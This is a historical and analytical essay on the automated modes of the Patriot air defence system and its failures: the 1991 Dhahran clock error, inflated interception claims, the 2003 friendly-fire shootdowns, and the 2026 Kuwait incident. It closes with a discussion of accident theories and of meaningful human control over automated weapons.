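So far, no earlier warning is known about two failures, the IFF window that stayed behind at the airport and the track number that passed from one aircraft to another. Operators who used the equipment every day may well have complained about both. The danger to airliners, however, had already been raised. On 8 June 1988, less than four weeks before Flight 655 was shot down, an American warship ordered a British Airways flight near Dubai to turn, which brought it close to another airliner. Air traffic controllers in Dubai protested, and the American embassy sent a letter of apology.

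## The Patriot missile defence system

The US Army brought Patriot into service in January 1984 to shoot down aircraft, and from 1988 it adapted the system to stop short-range ballistic missiles as well. A battery has a large flat radar, several launchers on trailers and a control van in which a crew of two runs the engagement. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. An Air Force command above the battalion follows all air traffic in the region and can give or withhold permission to fire.

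Much of the public record about Patriot crews comes from John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on the system in the late 1970s. He warned the Army about it in 1992, led a study of its accidents in 2004 and has written their history since. He is well informed and critical of his own profession, but he is also writing about events that proved him right.

### The two modes

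The computer classifies each object the radar detects by its speed, height and path. One class is the anti-radiation missile, a weapon like HARM that homes in on radars. The class determines which firing rules apply. In 2003 a crew could fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence without asking anyone, because such a missile would probably be heading for their own radar.

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, which waits for an operator's approval, and an automatic mode, which does not. Operators can abort an interceptor in flight in either mode. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, considers semi-automatic mode a small step beyond Hawk, the Army's previous air defence missile, and automatic mode a break with everything before it. He mainly objects that automatic mode is close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence what the computer attacks.

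An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that his company had adapted the rules for automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down Soviet nuclear warheads. The Army had run Safeguard at a single site in North Dakota for a few months before closing it in 1976.

Safeguard's crew gave permission to start, and the computer then controlled most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable. An object falling from the edge of space during a nuclear attack was very likely to be a warhead or a decoy, and firing by mistake would have done little harm compared with failing to stop a warhead. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where airliners, friendly fighters, drones and missiles all fly. The same rules were much more likely to select the wrong target there, possibly an aircraft with people aboard.

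### From 1984 to the first Gulf War

Some Army officers wanted automatic mode to be the normal way to use Patriot. Studies that Hawley worked on between the late 1970s and 1984 supported the opposite view, at least for attacks on aircraft. They found that the firing rules were "brittle", meaning they worked in the situations their designers had planned for but were unreliable in unusual or ambiguous ones. For example, an operator with enough time and experience might recognise a damaged friendly aircraft returning home, but a rule about speed and height would not.

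The Army accepted the advice, and its 1984 guidance told units not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the software because it was available and might be needed against a massed Soviet attack.

In 1991, units defending Saudi Arabia and Israel against Iraq's Scud missiles switched Patriot to automatic mode, because a ballistic missile arrives too quickly for a crew to work through each step of an engagement. On 18 January, a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, fired at what appeared to be an incoming Scud and reported a hit. Newspapers around the world celebrated the first interception of a ballistic missile in combat. Later analysis found that Iraq had fired nothing at Saudi Arabia that day, and that the battery had probably reacted to a false track.

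Hawley also heard anecdotal reports of several near misses with friendly aircraft during the war. Crews attributed them to classification and identification errors, and no aircraft was lost.

### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks housing American soldiers near Dhahran and killed 28 of them. A Patriot battery covering the area did not fire. The General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

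The computer counted tenths of a second from the moment it started up, and multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The computer's 24-bit register cut the number off at about 0.0999999046, which is too small by 0.0000000954. The error grew with every tick. The battery had been running for about 100 hours:

100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks

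3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds

After detecting a missile, the computer predicted where it would be a moment later, and the radar checked only a narrow band of distance around that point. By the auditors' figures, a Scud travels roughly 2,000 metres a second, so a timing error of 0.34 seconds moved the band by nearly 700 metres.

| Hours of running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in where the radar looked (metres) |
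|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, the band the radar searched would have shifted enough to put the target at its edge. At 100 hours the shift was five times as large. The radar found nothing in the band, so the computer treated the first detection as a false alarm.

The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in 1992 why the Patriot's slow clock affected its predictions, which depended on the time between two radar readings. Programmers had put a more accurate time conversion into some parts of the software to help it deal with fast missiles, but had missed others. The computer was therefore subtracting a time with the clock error from a time without it. If both times had contained the same error, it would have nearly cancelled out.

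Israeli crews had noticed the drift and told the Americans on 11 February. The Army finished corrected software within five days. On 21 February it warned units that "very long run times" could throw off the radar, but did not say how long that was. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery for many hours at a time, because its designers had expected it to move often to avoid attack. Restarting the computer took about a minute and would have reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud attack there.

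The clock error may not have caused the 28 deaths, because Patriot's record in that war gives little reason to think an interceptor would have destroyed the Scud.

### How many Scuds Patriot hit

Ten days before the Dhahran attack, President George H. W. Bush visited the factory that made Patriot and told its workers the system had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. The official figures fell over the next year and a half.

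| Date | Source | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | President Bush | 41 of 42 Scuds intercepted, or 98% |
| Later in 1991 | US Army | Success in over 80% of engagements in Saudi Arabia and over 50% in Israel |
| April 1992 | US Army | Over 70% and over 40% |
| September 1992 | General Accounting Office | Strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9% |

Part of the gap comes from the word "intercepted". An Army general later told Congress that it meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky. Iraq had also lengthened its Scuds to make them fly further, and many broke up as they fell, which left the radar with several pieces to choose from. An interceptor could explode close to a Scud, or hit its empty fuel tank, and still leave the warhead to fall to the ground.

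The last figure is the share of engagements for which the auditors found strong evidence of success. Some of the others may also have succeeded, so it is not a success rate. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied news footage and concluded that Patriot had destroyed very few warheads, perhaps none. The Army and the manufacturer answered that television cameras were too slow to record the moment of interception. Nobody had set up the instruments needed to settle the question.

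The early figures did lasting damage because the Army believed them. Hawley describes the Army as "very full of itself" about Patriot after the war. The 1984 advice had concerned aircraft, and the war provided no evidence against it, but officers came away more generally confident in automatic mode.

### The warning of 1992

Hawley was working on another air defence project at Fort Bliss in Texas, the home of the Army's air defence school, when he read psychologists' research since the 1940s on automation and human attention. He concluded that the Army was heading for trouble. He urged the people responsible for designing the system and training its crews to be cautious, but by his own account "got nowhere". He then wrote a paper, "The Human Side of Automation", that applied the research to air defence. His project ended late in 1992 and he moved to other work.

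The Army did nearly the opposite of what the research recommended. It cut training for operators and crews and staffed the vans with less experienced people, on the common assumption that a more automatic system needs less skill. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its soldiers, adds that tests during these years showed the computer misclassifying objects. Engineers did not fully correct the fault, and word of it did not reach the training courses. The official view was that operators would catch such mistakes, but nobody had tested whether they could.

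The review reflects badly on his own colleagues, who had mostly studied controls and displays and given operators questionnaires, as if Patriot were still a manually operated weapon. Their reports on Patriot over twenty years never mention the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant or the *Vincennes* shootdown, though both had been widely discussed in their field.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado bomber was descending towards its base in Kuwait. Its path matched a Patriot battery's computer criteria for an anti-radiation missile diving at the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, received no reply, and fired, killing the Tornado's airmen, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

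The Ministry of Defence published the findings of the British inquiry in 2004. The criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered weapons worldwide instead of those Iraq might have. The aircraft's IFF had probably lost power without the crew noticing. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its soldiers lacked the wider picture of air traffic that other units had. They had also learned to recognise threats in general, but had not practised spotting false alarms.

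The inquiry found that the American crew had followed their rules and had about a minute to decide. Hawley puts the time at less than ten seconds. The crew could have asked another unit about a strange contact in a minute, but not in ten seconds. The British also thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course enough for the computer to reclassify it. But the crew had been taught not to wait, and an Army saying of the time was to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

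On this account, a person fired the missile. In semi-automatic mode, a person's approval is supposed to be the safeguard, but it did not protect the Tornado because the Patriot crew knew only what the computer showed them and had not been trained to doubt it. Hawley later wrote that an automatic system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". That describes this case well, though it overstates the general one, since even a poorly trained crew may hesitate.

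Pilots soon became wary of Patriot. On 24 March an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a missile radar was tracking him, and he fired a HARM anti-radar missile at it. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery south of Najaf, and nobody was hurt.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted someone to double-check each target before the system fired. They kept the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but it could not fire until a soldier returned a launcher to ready.

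On 2 April the radar display at a battalion headquarters showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Engineers later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the officer in charge, ordered the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he meant that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and the computer had already selected a target, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

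The interceptor was a PAC-3, a new type that destroys its target by flying into it and uses its own small radar for the last part of the flight. It searched the area where the incoming missile should have been, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley's 2007 account was slightly different: he wrote that the computer had mistaken the F/A-18 itself for a ballistic missile. The difference matters because better classification rules would help if the computer had misread a real aircraft, but would do little about a track that corresponded to nothing. His later version is probably the better one, since it is more detailed and explains the role of interference.

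The standby rule was sensible, but it failed because the word "ready" was misleading. An order to get ready to fire would ordinarily come before the decision to fire, but in the mode the batteries were in, that order was the decision. Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know which mode they were in or forgot it under pressure.

Automatic mode on that day also applied only to ballistic missiles, the limit most people would have recommended after the Tornado was shot down. This did not protect the F/A-18, because a limit on target type works only when the machine identifies the type correctly.

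An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptor after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and a clear case of hindsight. The Air Force went further and took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each shot. That permission could seldom arrive in time to stop a ballistic missile. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction would have done.

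### Two errors in 41,000 flights, or two in eleven

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, and American Patriot batteries shot down two of the aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. Nine of the batteries' eleven engagements were against Iraqi missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent were mistakes.

Both figures are correct. A pilot deciding whether to take off would want the first, but a soldier in the van looking at a target the computer has just recommended needs the second.

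They differ so much because real targets were rare. If each sortie and each Iraqi missile counts as one object, the base rate of real targets was 9 in 41,009, or about 0.02 per cent. The share of correct alarms, using the formula from the introduction, is bh / (bh + (1 − b)f), where b is 0.00022, h is 1 if Patriot engaged every missile it should have, and f is 2 in 41,000. This gives about 82 per cent. Even a false-alarm rate of about one in 20,000 produced two wrong targets for every nine right ones.

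The next table keeps those two mistakes and varies the number of Iraqi missiles. Only the second row happened.

| Missiles engaged | Friendly aircraft engaged | Share of engagements that were mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2 | 2% |
| 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 0 | 2 | 100% |

The machine performs equally well in every row. With 90 missiles, a crew would have been right to trust it almost without question, and Safeguard's designers had expected that kind of war. With only nine missiles, engineers would have had to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 450,000 to bring the share of mistakes down to 1 per cent.

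These calculations simplify the war. Many of the 41,000 sorties never came near a Patriot battery, while others passed several. Two accidents are also too few to establish a precise rate. If chance alone decided how many occurred, two would be unsurprising for any true rate between about one in 6,000 sorties and one in 170,000. The Iraqi air force did not fly at all during the invasion, so practically every aircraft on the crews' screens was friendly, and they could have known this beforehand.

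### The nine that worked

In 2004 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It called the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The panel was satisfied that eight engagements had succeeded and thought the ninth probably had. None of the missiles killed or injured anyone. One had been heading for the headquarters of the coalition's land forces in Kuwait.

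These results were far better than those of 1991, and the evidence was better too, because other sensors had recorded most of the engagements. The targets were also easier, because Iraq's missiles had a shorter range than the stretched Scuds of 1991 and did not break up on the way down as the Scuds had.

Nobody can say how many lives the nine interceptions saved. Some of the missiles might have landed in the desert, but a single hit on a crowded headquarters could have killed more people than died at Dhahran. On any reasonable guess, Patriot saved more people on its own side than the three men it killed. That would justify their deaths only if the Army could not have had the interceptions without them, and the panel's other findings suggest that it could have.

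The panel identified three weaknesses. IFF had performed badly, as it had in many training exercises, and the panel said it was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Patriot and the other air defence systems shared information poorly, so a battery might not know what a neighbouring radar had already identified. Finally, the operating method was largely automatic, and crews learned from it to trust the software. The panel thought this method suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq's attack was light. It recommended giving operators more control and training them on confusing situations without telling them in advance what to expect.

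### Blind faith and rote drills

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory for a separate study. In his email, he described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and asked how anyone could be alert at the right time.

Hawley and his colleagues interviewed people around Fort Bliss, watched crews train and read the classified reports of the accident boards. They traced the accidents to a series of earlier decisions. Designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out what the operators would have to do. The Army had what one board called a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". Training consisted of what another passage called rote drills, in which crews practised a fixed sequence until they could do it quickly, much as they practised setting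 up the launchers. The Army then certified them as ready for combat, and moved them to other jobs before they had become good at this one. One board thought Patriot was too deadly for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

In Hawley's view, the soldiers in the vans had done what the Army taught them to do. His explanation is persuasive, but it covers 25 years and includes nearly everyone, so it is hard to say which single change would have saved the Tornado. The British findings are more useful for that. Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles, a working radio link or a short delay might each have been enough.

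He also gave his 1992 paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A few days later he saw a copy on the desk of one of the investigators, who told him it "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

### What had changed by 2017

After the war, the Army wrote new software and tested it with a Patriot unit in 2006. It also tested a larger command post, modelled on the control room of an Aegis cruiser, because it had accepted that two people in a van could no longer manage the work. Hawley's team watched the unit prepare. The soldiers completed their scheduled training but did not reach the required standard. In simulated engagements during the test, they attacked friendly aircraft far too often, in the same way as Patriot units had in 2003. The Army still described the system as in good order when it asked to release the software.

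By Hawley's 2017 review, the Army had made some improvements. He thought the most important was that the Army now admitted the system could be wrong. More people checked a decision to fire, and trainees practised incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question the computer's classification. The Air Force still controlled permission to shoot.

However, training courses were not much longer than before, and soldiers still changed jobs too soon to become experts. Crews still made the old mistakes when tests departed from the script. Pentagon rules required "positive human control" of such weapons, but nobody had defined the term, and he had seen officials treat "a warm body" at the controls as enough.

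Hawley wanted to keep automatic mode. People approving each shot would be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles, and a crew that distrusted the system too much could be as dangerous as one that trusted it blindly. He wanted crews to learn from experience when to trust the system, but he doubted that training could solve the problem completely. By then he thought it was unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automatic system reliably. His recommendations therefore look like ways to reduce accidents rather than eliminate them.

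### Kuwait, March 2026

Just after 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait. All six airmen ejected and survived. US Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" in a statement that day, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), and said that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones had been attacking at the time.

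New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* described the general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot battery had shot down the US F-15s, but noted that the Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources had implicated a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited its own sources for the fighter account. Central Command declined to comment because it was still investigating.

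Video then considerably weakened the case against Patriot. *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) describes footage that shows an F/A-18 and a burning F-15E close together in one frame. The damage suggested small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind, and a Patriot interceptor would not have caused it. Nobody had confirmed that the footage was genuine, though Newdick thought it was. A former F/A-18 pilot told him that a pilot might fire one such missile by accident, but not three.

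In May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) attributed all three losses to a Kuwaiti F/A-18. Naylor's *F-15E pilot downed over Iran had been shot down a month prior* (2026), which drew on current and former Air Force officials, did the same. The latest official list, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, records three F-15Es destroyed by friendly fire over Kuwait but does not identify the shooter. The F/A-18 probably shot them down, but the evidence comes from video and unnamed officials rather than a published investigation.

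If the reports are right, a pilot attacked three friendly aircraft in a row while close enough to see them. Pilots had made this kind of mistake before. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq to identify them, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing 26 people. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot had to eject near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, according to a preliminary Central Command assessment quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). On present evidence, the Kuwait incident should not be counted among Patriot's friendly-fire cases, though the system's history made it reasonable to suspect that it was responsible.

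### The verdicts on Patriot

Events confirmed the fear behind the 1984 guidance, that automatic firing rules would target friendly aircraft in a crowded sky. The Tornado case matches that fear most closely, because an ordinary descent happened to fit a broad rule. The F/A-18 case matches it loosely, because the computer was reacting to interference and the interceptor found the aircraft afterwards.

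Hawley's 1992 warning, which was more specific about people, also proved correct. He expected crews to trust the machine too much and to be unready when it failed. The only account of the warning is his own, but the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry reached similar conclusions about training, and those don't depend on whether he foresaw the problem. The Army can't claim it didn't know, since it had followed much the same advice in 1984.

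Patriot did not stop ballistic missiles as promised in 1991, when official claims of its success were badly inflated, but it largely did in 2003. The Army had little reason to become more confident in the system after the first war, but it did, and crews took that confidence into the second.

No one is known to have predicted the clock error before the war, so it provisionally counts as an unvoiced failure. Israeli crews did report it two weeks before the Dhahran attack. Confusion over the meaning of "ready" provisionally counts as a second unvoiced failure. Commanders had introduced the standby rule only days before the attack, so they had little time to learn how people would use it. A rehearsal with unloaded launchers would probably have exposed the problem in an afternoon.

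## Which fears came true, which did not, and which nobody voiced

Most of the main fears about self-guiding machines came true for some machines but not others, so a single verdict on each fear would be misleading.

| Concern | Who voiced it | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to bystanders | Newberry in 1906 and Satow in 1907, about mines; American computer scientists in 1984–85, about automated weapons | Mines sank neutral ships in both world wars; *Vincennes* shot down an airliner after her crew overlooked correct data | Confirmed for mines; misplaced for *Vincennes* |
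| Attack on one's own side | Torpedo engineers in the 1940s; Patriot's advisers by 1984 | Torpedoes from crashed aircraft hit a tanker and, almost certainly, HMS *Biter*; Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft | Misplaced for the Mark 24 torpedo; confirmed for Patriot |
| Capture and copying | General Arnold and other Allied commanders, about the proximity fuze | Germany captured shells but made no copy; a spy gave a fuze to the Soviet Union | Misplaced; no verdict on what Germany might have done before December 1944 |
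| Jamming | Arnold and Vannevar Bush, about the proximity fuze | An American engineer jammed it in a test; there is no known case of an enemy doing so | Unfounded during the war |
| Failure to work | Destroyer crews and a physicist in 1938–39, about American torpedoes; many scientists, about the proximity fuze; critics in Congress, about Aegis | The torpedoes often failed until late 1943; the fuze worked; Aegis has never faced a mass attack | Confirmed for the torpedoes; unfounded for the fuze; open for Aegis |
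| Loss of the machine's whereabouts | Newberry in 1906, about mines | Iran could not find all its mines in 2026, according to American officials | Confirmed, if the officials are right |
| Inattentive operators | Mackworth in 1948, Bainbridge in 1983, Hawley in 1992 | Patriot crews trusted the computer too much; the *Vincennes* crew were overloaded | Confirmed as a fear of poor supervision; boredom alone explains little |
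| Blame falling on nobody | Newberry in 1906, about mines | Nobody could prove whose mine had sunk a ship; after air defence accidents, attention mostly fell on the crews | Confirmed for mines; did not happen with air defence |

When air defence systems shot down the wrong aircraft, officials usually blamed the crew and overlooked faults in how the system was designed and organised. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding counted more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the 153-page inquiry into the *Vincennes* shootdown, and none to RCA, the company that developed the ship's Aegis system. After an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people, a general in the Revolutionary Guards said that any mistake "was made by one of our members". Bode and Watts use this case in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) to argue that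 operators often carry the responsibility for other people's faults in design and organisation. One exception was the British inquiry of 2004, which criticised Patriot's classification rules as well as the crew's training.

### Failures that somebody had foreseen

A fear classed as unvoiced has to be reclassified if someone finds an earlier warning. Ding quotes Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis at RCA in the mid-1970s and had served on ships with similar equipment in the Vietnam War. Jaffe wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. By his own account he "wound up literally screaming" at his boss about it, but the display went to sea without the indicator. The crew of *Vincennes* later reported a climbing airliner as descending. If Jaffe's memory is accurate, this fear was voiced and came true.

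The General Accounting Office had also been examining how the Navy tested Aegis. It finished its interviews in March 1988, four months before the shootdown, and published a long list of limitations three weeks after the shootdown. According to Ding, crews could often predict the direction, timing and type of a test attack, partly because other aircraft left the area shortly before it began.

People also knew about the depth fault in American torpedoes, Patriot's drifting clock and the failing IFF on *Gettysburg* before these faults did their worst damage. The warnings either reached an official who did not believe them or never reached the people on duty. Two of the clearest failures that still count as ones nobody warned about are the torpedoes that broke loose from crashing aircraft and the order to bring Patriot launchers to "ready". Both came from how people handled the weapon, which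 sensor tests would not have covered.

### The device and the people around it

Before 1988, Congress and the Navy mostly argued about whether Aegis could hit enough missiles. They paid much less attention to how tired or frightened sailors would read its displays. The Army made a similar mistake with Patriot when it improved the computer and cut the training.

Telling investigators to look at the team is not enough, because it also matters who investigates. The Bureau of Ordnance blamed failures of the Mark 6 torpedo exploder on its users' maintenance and aim, which was one reason the faults in the device lasted so long. The Bureau was judging its own product, and Ding observes that serving officers usually staff accident boards and are reluctant to implicate the senior officials who bought the equipment.

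### New uses and unsuitable settings

People often judged a machine by its original purpose. Engineers designed Aegis for the open ocean and Patriot for frequent moves, but the Navy sent *Vincennes* into the crowded Gulf and the Army left a Patriot battery running in one place for days. The rules that delegates wrote at The Hague covered contact mines but not the influence mines that followed.

However, the Allies moved the proximity fuze from ships' guns to field artillery in 1944 with great success and no known disaster. A gunner still aimed every shell, so the fuze had little chance of selecting the wrong target. A new use seems most dangerous when the machine also helps choose what it attacks, because the new surroundings contain different things it could mistake for an enemy.

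People also tended to fear a broken machine more than a working one in the wrong place. The 1907 Convention required a mine to become harmless if it broke loose, but a sound mine could stay moored in a shipping lane. Satow and others had feared such mines, although they failed to get the votes to restrict them. Governments could agree that machines should not break, but a rule about where to put them would have deprived some navies of an advantage.

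People were right to fear breakdowns, but they wrongly assumed that a machine in good order would also be safe. Breakdowns did a great deal of harm, including those of mine cables, the steering of *Tang*'s torpedo and *Gettysburg*'s IFF. But Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* attributes the Patriot accidents of 2003 mainly to the setting, a sky with far more friendly aircraft than missiles.

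### The harm of not delegating

Critics of these machines seldom counted the people who died because a machine was switched off or held back. USS *Stark* had a gun that could have fired by itself, but the crew left it on standby. The ban on using proximity fuzes over land probably led to the deaths of many Allied soldiers. An article in War on the Rocks argues that keeping a person in the loop sometimes gives worse results, for example when a ship must defend itself faster than any person can act.

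The machines' sponsors, on the other hand, rarely overlooked this harm, because it was their main selling point. Castiglia cited it at The Hague on behalf of weak ships fleeing pursuit, and the Navy cited it to sell Aegis. Sponsors also had an incentive to exaggerate it, and inflated claims for Patriot in 1991 helped persuade the Army that its crews could rely on the computer.

*Stark* is a weaker example than it first appears. Bode and Watts write that the ship had been watching the Iraqi jet for an hour, so the crew were not simply too slow. Automatic mode might well have saved the ship that evening, but it might also have fired at somebody harmless if left on for months in the same waters. Comparing the two policies would require figures for how often each kind of mistake would have happened, and there are none.

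### Perrow and his critics

The American sociologist Charles Perrow began studying accidents after the one at Three Mile Island in 1979. He argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity here means that parts affect each other in ways the designers did not expect and the operators cannot follow. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads to the rest before anyone can stop it. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add parts and so create new ways to fail. At Chernobyl, for example, a test of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown.

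The second Patriot shootdown of 2003 fits this theory well. The Army had just introduced a new safety rule, and the order to go to "ready" released a shot that the computer had already prepared. Ding adds that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. None of these alone would have killed the F/A-18's pilot.

Few of the other accidents are "normal" by Perrow's definition, which requires that everyone tried very hard to be safe (Perrow, 2012, *Getting to Catastrophe*). He excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima because he blames both on bad management, which at Fukushima included ignoring warnings of earthquakes and tsunamis. The same test would exclude the Mark 6, the Tornado and *Gettysburg*.

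The theory also explains little about mines, which probably killed more bystanders than all the other machines in the table combined. A contact mine is simple and is connected only to its anchor. It kills the wrong people because nobody identifies a ship before it sets off the mine.

The engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) make a different objection in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They say Perrow treats backup equipment as the only technical remedy. Designers can also remove a hazard, loosen the links between parts, or fit an interlock, a device that blocks a dangerous action. Many of these measures make a system simpler. Designers also don't have to foresee every cause of an accident, since a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone knowing why it might sink. The depth ceiling on the Mark 24 torpedo was one such measure, although it evidently failed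 to protect *Biter*.

### Organisations that seldom fail

Researchers at the University of California studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts spent time on American aircraft carriers, where young crews launch and land jets on a crowded, moving deck. They found that even the lowest-ranking sailor there had a duty to stop flight operations at once if he saw danger. His superiors might question his judgement later, but they would not punish him for being wrong.

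Almost the whole crew of an aircraft carrier changes every 40 months or so. Hawley blamed frequent reassignments for the inexperience of Patriot crews, but turnover did not have that effect on the carriers, and Rochlin and colleagues even thought it helped. Newcomers arrived constantly, so the crew never stopped training and kept questioning old habits. Turnover probably does the most damage where training consists of fixed drills, as with Patriot crews.

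When the Navy cut one carrier's training period by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw the risks to people and equipment rise. The *Gettysburg* inquiry later reached a similar conclusion about joint training.

But *Gettysburg* was defending an aircraft carrier, as part of the kind of force the researchers had admired. One explanation, from Dulac and colleagues, is that the researchers watched carriers in peacetime, when a captain can delay a landing or send an aircraft elsewhere, so the work was less tightly coupled than it looked. Combat removes much of that slack, and they cite *Vincennes* as a sign that reliability may not survive it. *Organizing for Reliability* also notes that the original studies covered only parts of larger organisations, such as a carrier's flight operations but not its handling of weapons. The research gives good advice on how to run a crew, but it doesn't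 show that a well-run crew will avoid shooting at the wrong aircraft in a war.

### Ding on how the military buys software

Ding thinks both theories begin too late, because they concentrate on what happens once a machine is in service. American defence contractors have usually developed software by the waterfall method. They agree the requirements, then design, build, test and deliver the system in that order. The people who will use it mostly comment near the end, when changes are expensive. Jaffe recalled that the Navy's review of the Aegis requirements was one meeting of a few hours.

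According to Ding, this leads to accidents in three ways: crews get confusing displays, developers miss faults because they do not know how crews will use the system, and users often find faults too late for a redesign. He cites a study of military aviation accidents in which 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that affected safety were made at the concept stage.

Ding's other examples come from outside air defence. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker after her crew became confused about which station controlled the steering, and ten sailors died. The Navy had replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens without consulting its own human-factors specialists. By contrast, an Air Force unit called Kessel Run developed flight-planning software with constant feedback from its users. When the software struggled under the load of the Kabul evacuation in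 2021, the unit made several fixes within 12 hours. Ding accepts that the evacuation was a single mission and that a failure there would have had different consequences from a mistaken missile launch.

Jaffe's story strongly supports Ding, but the clock error at Dhahran supports him less than he thinks. He argues that a better Army organisation could not have prevented that failure. Yet the Army already knew about the fault, and a clear order to restart the computer every day would have prevented the failure.

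In another way, his argument applies more widely than he claims. He suggests that step-by-step development may suit hardware, whose faults are easier to predict. But the Mark 6 was hardware, and the Bureau kept it from its users until a few months before the war, with the results he would expect from bad software. The makers of the proximity fuze kept testing and changing their design, much as Kessel Run did.

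### The Navy and the Army compared

The Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot have similar modes, from manual to automatic, which makes them useful for comparing the two services. Kahn and colleagues, at Georgetown University, found that the Army, in guidance from 2002, told Patriot crews to fight in automatic mode by default. The Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying each contact, which they could do by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. Although the Navy tended to rely on people where the Army relied on the machine, both services shot down aircraft they should have left alone.

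In a comparison published in November 2024, Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 training manual in which the Navy warned sailors that IFF equipment might not be working properly. In the same passage, the Navy nevertheless told crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if they were short of time and got no correct reply. In December 2024, *Gettysburg*, whose IFF was faulty, shot down an American jet.

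The comparison has weaknesses. The Army had to stop ballistic missiles, which gave it a better reason to prefer automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues also treat *Vincennes* as a case of bias against the machine and write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, but Aegis could not do that. Bode and Watts put more weight on the difficulty of working with such a complicated machine under stress, which fits the ship's tapes better.

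### Bode and Watts on the erosion of control

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems and looked closely at accidents involving four of them. The four were Aegis, Patriot, the Russian-made Buk, which shot down a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014 and killed 298 people, and the Tor, which shot down the Ukrainian airliner over Tehran.

They argue that engineers handed tasks to these machines one upgrade at a time. Operators ended up having to check, within seconds, a judgement whose basis they may not understand, a job that looks small but is almost impossible. They also argue that armed forces got used to this amount of control without any government announcing that it was enough, and that these habits now influence what diplomats will accept in a treaty on autonomous weapons. In an interview for *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026), Bode asked whether the person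 is really in control or just rubber-stamping the machine's answer.

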